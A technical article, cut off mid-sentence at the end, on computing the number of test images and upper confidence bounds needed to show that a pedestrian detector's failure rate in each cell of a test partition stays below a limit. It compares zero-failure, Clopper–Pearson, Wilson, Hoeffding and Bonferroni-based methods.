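# Sample sizes and error bounds for the cells of a perception test partition

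## Test cells, failure rates and confidence bounds

A perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A pedestrian detector, for example, takes a camera image and returns a box around each person it finds. Test teams often divide the conditions such a system will meet into cells, such as "night, rain, pedestrian partly hidden", and examine each cell separately, because a good average over all conditions can hide one in which the system fails often. To state, with a known risk of error, that the failure rate in a cell is below some limit, a team needs enough test inputs from that cell. Methods for calculating how many come from sampling statistics and from software reliability engineering, the study of how often a program will fail in use. The number also depends on what the team counts as a cell, an input and a failure.

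### Attributes and cells

In this example, a test team uses ten attributes to describe the operating conditions of a car's pedestrian detector, which is a neural network. An attribute is a property of an input with a finite list of values, and here each has four. Lighting is daylight, dusk, lit night or unlit night. Weather is clear, rain, fog or snow. Distance and occlusion (how much of the pedestrian another object hides) are each divided into four ranges. The other six attributes are the pedestrian's height, clothing, walking direction and pace, the background, and the car's speed.

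A cell is the set of all inputs that share one combination of attribute values. Every image of a pedestrian has exactly one value for each attribute, so the cells for full combinations form a partition, meaning that each image falls in exactly one of them. There are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 such cells, so a million images drawn at random from real traffic would average less than one per cell.

Test teams usually fall back on t-way cells, which fix the values of t chosen attributes and leave the others free. "Night and rain" is a 2-way, or pairwise, cell. The pedestrian in it may be near or far, tall or short. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that t attributes with v values each have v<sup>t</sup> combinations. Ten four-valued attributes form 45 pairs with 4<sup>2</sup> = 16 combinations each, which gives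 720 pairwise cells.

| Attributes fixed | Ways to choose them | Cells per choice | Cells in all | Average share of inputs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about one in a million |

There are fewer pairwise cells than full cells, but the pairwise cells overlap. Each image belongs to one full cell and to 45 pairwise cells, one for each pair of attributes. The 720 pairwise cells therefore do not form a partition, although the 16 cells for any single pair do.

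The same growth occurs in real projects, even simple ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the complete safety argument for the detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The scope was limited to clear days on empty rural roads with at most one pedestrian, but six attributes with three to six values each still gave 2,430 combinations.

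### What counts as one failure

A pedestrian detector's failure rate depends on whether misses are counted per image or per encounter. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, the camera takes ten images a second, and the detector finds her in 27 of the 30 images. The per-image failure rate is 10%. The encounter does not count as a failure if failure means missing her in every image, but it does if failure means missing her in three successive images and the three misses were consecutive.

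SMIRK's requirements use several units. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. False detections within 80 metres may not exceed 0.1% per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres may go undetected in more than one frame (20%). Converting one of these limits into another requires knowing how misses cluster in time.

The sample size also depends on the unit. The Caltech benchmark, a standard set of video filmed from a car in city traffic, has about 250,000 annotated frames with 350,000 boxes around people, according to *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015). It shows 2,300 different pedestrians, or roughly 150 boxes per person. The sample size is therefore 350,000 if the unit is a box and 2,300 if it is a pedestrian, and a team that chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick the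 one that makes them look better.

SMIRK's developers accepted a detection when the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5. Two of their published examples score 0.3 and 0.4 and count as false detections, although a pedestrian was there and braking would have been correct. False alarms need a separate partition because an image without a pedestrian has no value for the pedestrian's height or pace. Borg and colleagues built one with 324 combinations for cones, cubes and other objects.

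In the running example, each input is one image containing a pedestrian, and the detector fails on it when it returns no acceptable box for that pedestrian.

### Why a fixed network has a failure probability

An unmodified trained network gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so if it misses a pedestrian in an image once, it will always miss her in that image. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) notes that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically and not at random. This raises the question of what a "1% failure rate" could be a rate of.

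The randomness lies in which input arrives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the answer over from older software reliability theory and separates two sources of uncertainty. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures, and nobody knows which inputs the system will meet next. Write F(x) = 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and let P(x) be the probability that x is the next input in real use. The failure rate is then

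$$\theta = \sum_x F(x)\,P(x).$$

F is fixed, so the only randomness comes from P, the operational distribution, which describes how often inputs occur in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity for image classifiers, with an integral instead of the sum, and interprets it as the share of failures in an infinite sequence of independently selected inputs.

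A cell's failure rate depends on P. Suppose a cell has only 1,000 possible images and the network misses 20 of them, always the same 20. If all 1,000 are equally common, the failure rate is 2%. If those 20 show people in dark coats against a hedge, and each comes up four times as often as each of the other images, the rate rises to 80/1,060, or 7.5%, although the network has not changed. For the same reason, a detector can have different failure rates in Lisbon and Oslo, and a failure rate quoted without its operational distribution is incomplete.

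The partition splits P into two layers. The cell weight w<sub>c</sub> is the share of operational inputs that fall in cell c. Inside the cell, each input has the frequency P(x)/w<sub>c</sub>, which is the cell's own operational distribution, and the failure rate of the cell is

$$\theta_c = \sum_{x \in c} F(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{w_c}.$$

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a small example to show how ignoring the weights distorts measured accuracy. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy; another picks 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Weighted by Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but the proportions in their samples match no actual population.

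The weights are harder to find for street scenes than for pets. The weight of "night and rain" equals the share of night driving times the share of rainy driving only if rain is as common by night as by day, and with ten attributes there are many such dependencies. The weights of the 720 pairwise cells sum to 45, rather than to 1 as in a partition, because every image counts once for each of the 45 pairs of attributes.

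### Coverage and estimation

A test team can check whether it has tested a cell's condition at all (coverage) or measure how often the system fails there (estimation). These tasks need very different amounts of data.

In combinatorial testing, the branch of software testing that works with t-way cells, one test is enough to cover a cell. NIST's glossary entry *Variable value configuration coverage* defines the measure as the proportion of value combinations that appear in at least one test case. In a typical coverage report, NIST examined a spacecraft test set with 82 variables. The test set contained every value combination for 82% of the variable pairs, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of them. Both figures describe the test set, and an analyst could compute them without running the spacecraft's software.

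Borg and colleagues reduced SMIRK's 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios for pairwise coverage. The set must leave out at least five pairs, since six pedestrian types and five crossing angles already make 30. This reduction is sensible for finding gross errors, but it leaves very few scenarios in most pairwise cells, and a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The team also measured detection on a separate set of images and on eight slices of it, such as distant pedestrians and children.

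*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) reports two experiments that bear on whether the average over a covering test set can estimate the overall failure rate. The first chose test images for an object detector from a collection of labelled photographs so that every combination of two, three or four attribute values appeared, and compared the results with those from random samples of equal size. The combinatorial sets did not reproduce the developer's quality figures, and their make-up differed more from that of the data as the number of combined attributes rose. The second used a pedestrian classifier with a developer-reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Uniform selection over the cells again gave clearly different values, while selection according to estimated frequencies came close. The experiments are small, and their reference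 is the developer's own data, not real traffic. The direction of the result is still expected, because a set that treats rare and common cells alike gives rare cells too much weight in the average.

Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes two sets of satellite images, one of 21,151 and one of 10,849, for training a network to detect aircraft. The network trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but the network trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. Comparing the attribute combinations in each set could have predicted this odd result. Tests that look for gaps and faults rightly favour unusual and difficult cases. Zhao calls this debug testing and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which supports a claim about failures in use. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM products,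 in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

### What an upper confidence bound means

A cell's true failure rate may be higher than the rate observed in a test sample. An upper confidence bound is a limit on the true rate, computed from the test results. If we repeatedly drew fresh samples from the same cell and recomputed the bound, it would fall below the true rate in at most a stated fraction of repetitions, such as 5%.

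If 100 test teams each sample the same cell, where the same detector has a true failure rate of 3%, their bounds will differ because their samples differ. On average, at least 95 teams will report a bound of 3% or more, and at most five will report one that is too low. A team whose bound is too low cannot tell this from its own data.

The 95% is a property of the procedure. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which the guarantee concerns repeated sampling and must hold whatever the true value is, and stresses that a procedure is random while a computed interval is fixed. An interval that has already been computed therefore contains the true value either 100% or 0% of the time, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* states.

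A 95% upper bound of 1% does not mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. That probability can be much lower. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate detectors, of which 20 truly meet a 1% limit and 980 lie just above it. A test based on 95% bounds will pass about 5% of the 980, or 49 detectors, and at most all 20 of the good ones. About 70% or more of the detectors that pass are then over the limit, even though every bound came from a valid procedure. Stating the probability that a particular detector meets the limit requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how common good detectors were before the test.

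People who work with statistics often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have objected to that questionnaire, so the 2% may be too low. In other surveys, of medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered questions on intervals correctly.

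A bound also covers only one definition of failure, so it does not establish overall safety. A missed pedestrian may not lead to a collision, because a second sensor or the driver may intervene, and a detector that never misses a pedestrian may still trigger braking for shadows. Kläs and colleagues illustrate how specific a usable claim must be with a stop-sign recogniser that may miss a sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 99.99%. Supporting this claim with 100,000 test images, all containing a stop sign, requires fewer than 149 misses. The observed miss rate must therefore be below 0.15%, rather than 0.2%, to allow for the chance that the sample contains unusually few misses.

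### Two assumptions about the sample

Even with a frozen network and correct labels, the simple bounds hold only under two assumptions about how the test inputs were sampled.

1. The team draws the inputs at random from the cell's operational distribution.
2. It draws them independently of each other.

If both conditions hold, each test fails independently with the same probability θ<sub>c</sub>, so the number of failures among n inputs follows the binomial distribution. The sample sizes for a single cell are derived from this distribution.

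For the pairwise cell "night and rain", the first assumption requires the other eight attributes to vary in the sample as they do on actual rainy nights. Correctly labelled images do not meet this requirement if they all come from one wet week in one town, or from a simulator that generates all four distances equally often.

The second assumption, independence, rules out counting thirty successive images of one person as thirty draws, for example, because the images are far too similar. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls independence a postulate and gives the usual justification that demands on the system are rare and that the software and its environment effectively reset between them. This fits an emergency shutdown in a power plant quite well but is a poor fit for a camera that takes ten images a second.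 Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones, which makes the computed bound too low.

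## How many inputs one cell needs

When a team draws n inputs from a cell at random and independently, the number of failures depends on chance, n and the cell's failure rate θ. The way to show that θ is below a limit p with the fewest inputs is a zero-failure test, which a cell passes only if no input in its sample fails.

### Samples without a failure

Suppose the limit is 1% and the pedestrian detector's true failure rate in the cell "night and rain" is exactly 1%. The detector handles one random image correctly with probability 0.99, and n independent images with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. It therefore has a 37% chance of handling 100 images without a failure. This chance first drops below 5% at 299 images. A detector that fails more often than 1% is even less likely to pass, so a team that requires all 299 images to be handled correctly will accept a cell whose failure rate is 1%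 or higher at most 5% of the time.

In general, the team needs (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ α, where α is the accepted risk of error. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For p = 1% and α = 5%, the right side is −2.9957/−0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 inputs. Solving the same relation for the failure rate gives the upper confidence bound after n inputs without a failure, U = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>.

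For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is conservative. After 10 inputs without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on the failure rate | Inputs at 95% | Inputs at 99% | Inputs at 99.9% | Rule of three (95%) |
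|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 | 30,000 |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra inputs than lowering the limit on the failure rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 54% more inputs and cuts the risk that the limit is wrong to a fifth, while cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule of three to a limit of one failure in a billion runs, which takes three billion runs. The stop-sign claim of Kläs and colleagues (a miss rate of at most 0.2% at 99.99% confidence) needs only 4,601 images if the recogniser misses none of them, and their 100,000 images allow for some misses.

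The figure of 2,995 recurs in recent work on very different systems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for critical fields in financial documents and presents it as an illustration, not a universal sample size. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, derive it for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. They add that the bound does not predict error-free future tests. A pedestrian detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing 299 images without a miss, but it will still miss an average of 1.5 pedestrians in the next 299.

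### Samples with failures

If the detector misses someone, the team can still compute a bound. The standard one is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. It is the highest failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would not be too surprising. Suppose the team tests 300 images from "night and rain" and finds two misses, an observed rate of 0.67%.

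1. For a candidate rate q, the team computes the chance of two or fewer misses in 300 images. This is the sum of the chances of no miss, one miss and two misses: (1 − q)<sup>300</sup> + 300 q (1 − q)<sup>299</sup> + 44,850 q<sup>2</sup> (1 − q)<sup>298</sup>. The factor 44,850 is the number of ways to pick two images out of 300.
2. It raises q and watches this chance fall. The chance is 42% at q = 1%, 17% at 1.5%, 6.0% at 2% and 1.9% at 2.5%.
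3. It stops where the chance equals α. For α = 5% this happens at q = 2.08%, which is the 95% upper bound.

The bound falls below the true rate only if the sample contains so few failures that a count that low had less than a 5% chance. Such samples turn up in at most 5% of repetitions. For k failures among n inputs, the bound U solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\alpha,$$

and with k = 0 only the term (1 − U)<sup>n</sup> remains, which is the zero-failure formula again. Nobody has to search by hand, because U is also the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and any spreadsheet can compute that.

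Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the risk of error between its two ends. In an example from NIST's *Confidence intervals*, four of 20 units are defective, and the 90% interval runs from 7.1% to 40.1%. The upper end of that interval is a one-sided 95% bound. If a team uses the upper end of a 95% interval instead, 299 inputs without a failure give a bound of 1.23%, and the team would need 368 such inputs to get below 1%.

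Turning the calculation round gives the sample size for each number of failures that a test plan allows.

| Failures allowed (limit 1%) | Inputs at 95% | Inputs at 99% | Highest passing observed rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 662 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 838 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 1,001 | 0.39% |

The observed failure rate has to be well below the limit, and the gap narrows only slowly as the sample grows. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists 90% confidence bounds of 15.0% for ten failures in 100 cases (10%) and 3.1% for ten in 500 (2%).

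Each additional failure allowed raises the required number of inputs by less than the one before. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies on simulated tasks, gives the minimum number of test runs for a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence as 45, 77, 105 and 132 for zero to three failures. The increases are 32, 28 and 27 runs, and they shrink towards 20 (1/0.05). For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the increases are 174, 155 and 145 inputs, shrinking towards 100.

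The rule of three extends to these cases. When failures are rare and the sample is large, the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the 95% bound is about 3.00/n, 4.74/n, 6.30/n or 7.75/n for zero, one, two or three failures. For a 1% limit, this gives 300, 475, 630 and 776 inputs after rounding up, at most three more than the exact numbers.

The team must choose the plan before it sees any results. If it starts with the 299-input test, finds one miss, and then adds 174 images to try to pass the 473-input test, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Plans that let a team stop or continue depending on the results need their own calculation.

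### Other bounds and why they fail for rare failures

Statisticians have proposed many other bounds for a proportion, and most work well when failures are common. When failures are rare, some are too low and others require far too many inputs.

The textbook bound, also called the Wald bound, treats the observed rate θ̂ as normally distributed. It adds a margin to the observed rate:

$$U = \hat\theta + z\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n},$$

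with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With no failures θ̂ is zero, the margin is zero too, and the bound claims a perfect system after a single input. It is also unreliable when there are a few failures. If a detector's true rate is 1% and many teams each test it on 299 images, the bound is too low for every team that sees zero or one miss, which is 20% of them.

Larger samples do not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) computed how often the two-sided 95% version contains a true rate of 0.5%. The probability is 0.945 at 591 inputs but only 0.792 at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up 15% of all samples. Their interval ends at about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 inputs, so it no longer contains the true rate.

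The Wilson bound calculates the spread from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. After zero failures it equals z<sup>2</sup>/(n + z<sup>2</sup>), or about 2.7/n at 95% confidence, which is lower than the exact bound of about 3/n. A team using it would accept 268 inputs for a 1% limit, and a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 6.8% of the time. At 99% confidence the Wilson bound is too high, and it requires 536 inputs where 459 are enough.

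Brown and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval from Bayesian statistics, for samples of up to 40. They judge two-sided intervals largely by how close their coverage stays to 95%, and find the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often much higher. For a safety limit, drops in coverage below 95% matter more than the average coverage. After zero failures in n inputs, the one-sided Jeffreys bound is only about 1.9/n. About 191 inputs without a failure would therefore be enough to meet a 1% limit, but a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this test about 15% of the time.

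Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten one-sided methods for samples of 30. They preferred two that correct for skewness, one of which was their own. Near the extremes, coverage still fell to 90.1% for their method and 88% for the other. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%, but it was 100% for true failure rates under 9.5%, which is more conservative than the stated confidence requires.

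After zero failures, however, no method can give a tighter bound and keep its guarantee. Suppose a method gave a bound of 0.8% after 299 inputs without a failure. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.9% produces such a sample 6.7% of the time, and the bound would be wrong each time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which builds intervals around a perception system's error rates, uses Clopper–Pearson instead of Wilson intervals because its later safety argument needs guaranteed coverage, even though the intervals are wider.

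Two further bounds come from probability theory and hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including graded scores such as the overlap between two boxes. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed average. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) explains that this margin does not adapt to low variance. It suits a failure rate near 50%, where results vary most, but is just as wide at 0.1%, where they hardly vary. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a 1% limit takes 14,979 inputs even if none fails, and a 0.1% limit takes about 1.5 million.

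Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data. After zero failures that estimate is zero, and the common version by Maurer and Pontil reduces to 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)). As n grows, this shrinks at the same rate as the exact bound, but it is nearly three times as large at 95% confidence.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested a rule that turns a skin-lesion classifier's output into a recommended action, and counted an error whenever a cancer would have gone to routine follow-up. The rule made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer. Their test level was very strict, α ≈ 0.000037, because they divided a 5% risk among many claims. At that level the binomial bound on the error rate is 21.6%, Hoeffding's is 34.8% and the empirical Bernstein bound is 62.0%, so they refused to certify a 5% limit for this group. Even at ordinary 95%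 confidence, 42 cases would not have been enough, since the binomial bound is 6.9%.

| Bound after zero failures | 42 inputs, α = 0.000037 | 42 inputs, α = 5% | 299 inputs, α = 5% | Inputs for a 1% limit, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Wilson | 27% | 6.1% | 0.90% | 268 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 21.6% | 6.9% | 1.00% | 299 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 62.0% | 21.0% | 2.9% | 862 |
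| Hoeffding | 34.8% | 18.9% | 7.1% | 14,979 |

With more data, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's. With zero failures, this takes 52 inputs at α = 5% and about 130 at Li and Yu's level. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive tighter bounds for graded scores by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate average, and they rule out a candidate once the gambler has won enough. For pass or fail results with no failures, the largest such bet gives exactly the binomial bound, 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>, so this method cannot improve on it.

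### The chance that a good detector passes

The calculation so far limits the public's risk that a bad detector passes, but the developer also faces the risk that a good detector fails by bad luck. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, gets through 299 images without a miss with probability 0.999<sup>299</sup>, or 74%, so about one such detector in four fails. With 473 images and one miss allowed, its chance of passing rises to 92%.

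Every plan in the next table gives the same protection, because a detector at exactly 1% passes at most 5% of the time.

| Inputs | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | True rate that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 0.017% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 0.075% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 0.13% |
| 1,049 | 5 | over 99% | 98% | 57% | 0.25% |
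| 1,941 | 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 82% | 0.40% |

The 299-input test, which allows no failures, needs the fewest inputs but is very hard to pass. To pass it 95% of the time, a detector must have a failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit. A detector with a failure rate of half the limit fails the test 78% of the time, so failing it is weak evidence that a detector is bad.

The power of a test is the chance that a good system passes it. To design a plan, a team first decides how good it expects its detector to be and how often such a detector should pass. It then finds the smallest sample for each number of allowed misses, k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first plan with enough power. Adding inputs without allowing more misses lowers the power. With 472 images, the plan still allows no misses, and a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes only 62% of the time, less often than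 with 299. With one more image, the plan can allow one miss, which raises the chance to 92%. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, describe this oscillation and advise searching upwards from a small sample, because other searches can settle on a sample larger than necessary.

### Wiesbrock's formulas against the exact numbers

Wiesbrock, whose cat-and-dog example showed the effect of cell weights, also offers two formulas that replace this search. Both rest on the normal distribution. Write z<sub>q</sub> for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, α for the risk of passing a detector at the limit p, and β for the risk of failing a good detector with true rate θ. The power formula is then

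$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}+z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-\theta)^2}.$$

Wiesbrock suggests the formula for a detector that the team expects to fail at about half the limit. It gives 1,990 inputs for p = 1%, θ = 0.5%, α = 5% and β = 20%. The exact search gives 1,941 with 12 failures allowed, so the formula is only 2.5% too high. Krishnamoorthy and Peng studied a formula of the same form and found a similar gap for a 10% limit and a true rate of 5%, where the formula gives 183 inputs and exact calculation gives 179. They found larger gaps in other cases, and they treat the formula as a starting point for the search.

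The formula is less accurate when the detector is much better than the limit, because one or two failures then decide the result. For a true rate of 0.1% and the same risks, it gives 447 inputs. With that many, the team can allow no failures, and the detector passes 64% of the time instead of the intended 80%. The exact number is 473. If the team wants a 90% chance of passing, the formula gives 515, but the exact number is still 473.

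In the formula as Wiesbrock prints it, α is the risk of rejecting a good system and β is the risk of accepting a bad one, the reverse of the usage here. A team that swaps the 5% and 20% values by mistake gets 1,597 inputs. If it then applies the exact 95% bound, a detector at half the limit passes 72% of the time.

His other formula concerns the precision of an estimate. The team wants the true rate to lie within a distance d of the observed rate, and needs

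$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{d}\right)^2\hat\theta.$$

The team accepts the detector if the observed failure rate is below p − d. Wiesbrock states the formula for large samples, and with small ones the rule can pass a detector whose true failure rate is at the limit much more often than intended. With a limit p of 1% and 95% intervals, a team that expects to observe 0.5% and sets d = 0.5% needs 769 inputs and can accept at most three failures. A detector at the limit then passes 5.1% of the time, which is double the nominal 2.5% for one side of the interval but close to the usual 5%. If the team expects 0.1% and sets d = 0.9%, the formula gives 48 inputs, and the team can accept no failures. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after 48 inputs without a failure is 6%, and a detector at the limit passes 62% of the time.

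The error comes from the step where Wiesbrock replaces a lopsided Poisson distribution with a symmetric normal curve. The two distributions are similar when the team expects ten or twenty failures, but very different when it expects one or none. The earlier step, the Poisson approximation, came within three inputs of the exact sample sizes above. Exact calculation takes a fraction of a second, so the formulas are mainly useful for rough planning.

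### Why the size of the cell hardly matters

The exact formulas do not depend on the number of possible images in the cell. Each random draw has probability θ of picking a failing image, whether the cell holds ten thousand images or a trillion, so 299 draws are equally informative in both cases.

A cell's size affects how many inputs it needs only if the sample is a noticeable fraction of the cell. Suppose a cell has a finite number of equally common images, and the team never draws the same one twice. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, the team needs 258 correct results if the cell has 1,000 images, 294 if it has 10,000, 298 if it has 100,000 and 299 if it has a million. Liu and Kott make the same point for surveys. Sampling without repeats strictly calls for the hypergeometric distribution, which takes the population size into account, but the binomial is a good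 approximation when the population is much larger than the sample. The cell "night and rain" contains so many possible camera images that any sample is a negligible fraction of them.

A small cell therefore needs as many images as a large one for the same limit. If the team divides "night and rain" into its four distance ranges and wants a 1% limit for each, it needs 4 × 299 = 1,196 images instead of 299. Zero-failure tests for all 1,048,576 full combinations of the ten attributes would take about 314 million labelled images. That total allows a 5% risk of a wrong pass in each cell and does not correct for judging so many cells together.

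## Claims about every cell at once

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses exactly 1% of pedestrians in each of the 720 pairwise cells, so no cell meets a limit of "below 1%". If a team runs the 299-image zero-failure test in every cell, each cell has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and about 36 cells pass on average. How much these lucky passes matter depends on what the team then claims.

An acceptance claim is that every cell meets the limit, and the team rejects the system if any cell fails its test. With simultaneous bounds, the team reports an upper confidence bound for every cell and claims that all the bounds hold at once. With a certified list, the team names only the cells that passed and claims that each of them meets the limit.

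| Claim | What counts as an error | Risk per cell for 720 cells | Inputs per cell, 1% limit, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Accepting a system with a cell over the limit | 5% | 299 |
| Simultaneous bounds | Any bound below the true rate | 5%/720 | 953 |
| Certified list | Any listed cell over the limit | 5%/720 | 953 |

### Accepting the system only if every cell passes

For an acceptance claim, the team can test each cell at the ordinary 5% level, however many cells there are. Suppose "night and rain" is over the limit and the other 719 cells are fine. The team accepts the system only if all 720 cells pass, and "night and rain" is one of them. The chance that all pass therefore cannot exceed the chance that this one cell passes by luck:

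$$P(\text{all cells pass}) \le P(\text{the bad cell passes}) \le \alpha.$$

The argument does not depend on the number of cells or on whether the cells share images. More bad cells make a wrong acceptance less likely. If two disjoint cells each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance that both pass 299-image tests is 0.25%.

Statisticians call this the intersection-union test. The team wants to rule out a union of hypotheses (cell 1 is over the limit, or cell 2 is, and so on), and can do so only in the intersection, where every cell passes. The method suits any product that has to meet several standards. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* use it to decide whether to accept upholstery fabric, whose quality depends on more than one parameter.

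Berger (1980) shows in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that the rule for such products has exactly the consumer's risk (the risk of accepting a bad product) that the tester chose in advance, and that it minimises the producer's risk (the risk of having a good product rejected).

The similarly named union-intersection test works the other way round, giving a finding if any one of its component tests does. Berger corrected commenters who credited him with that method in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). If each component of a union-intersection test runs at 5%, the combined risk of a false finding is above 5%, so a team that wants to claim "at least one of our cells meets the limit" needs to test each cell at a stricter level.

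### The chance that a good system passes every cell

The acceptance rule exposes the public to little risk, but it can reject a system whose failure rate is far below the limit. Suppose a system has 100 disjoint cells, the team tests each with 299 inputs, and the true failure rate is 0.01% in every cell, one hundredth of the 1% limit. The system passes only if none of the 29,900 inputs fails, which has a probability of 0.9999<sup>29,900</sup>, or about 5%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of 0.00017%, about 1/5,800 of the limit.

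Allowing a few failures in each cell solves most of the problem. The next table shows the single-cell plans for a 1% limit applied to each of the 100 cells.

| Failures allowed per cell | Inputs per cell | Inputs for 100 cells | System passes if true rate is 0.01% everywhere | System passes if true rate is 0.1% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,900 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 473 | 47,300 | 90% | 0.02% |
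| 2 | 628 | 62,800 | over 99% | 7% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 104,900 | over 99% | 93% |

For the better system, 58% more inputs raise the chance that every cell passes from 5% to 90%. The system with a 0.1% failure rate needs 3.5 times as many inputs as the zero-failure plan for a similar chance, although any one of its cells passes the 473-input test 92% of the time. A plan for many cells therefore has to be based on the chance that all of them pass.

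### Bounds that must all hold together

If the team reports a separate 95% bound for each of 100 disjoint cells, the chance that all 100 are correct can be as low as 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%. The Bonferroni correction repairs this with one inequality, the union bound, which says that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If each of m cells gets a risk of α/m, then

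$$P(\text{at least one bound is too low}) \le m \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

Putting α/m in place of α in the zero-failure formula gives

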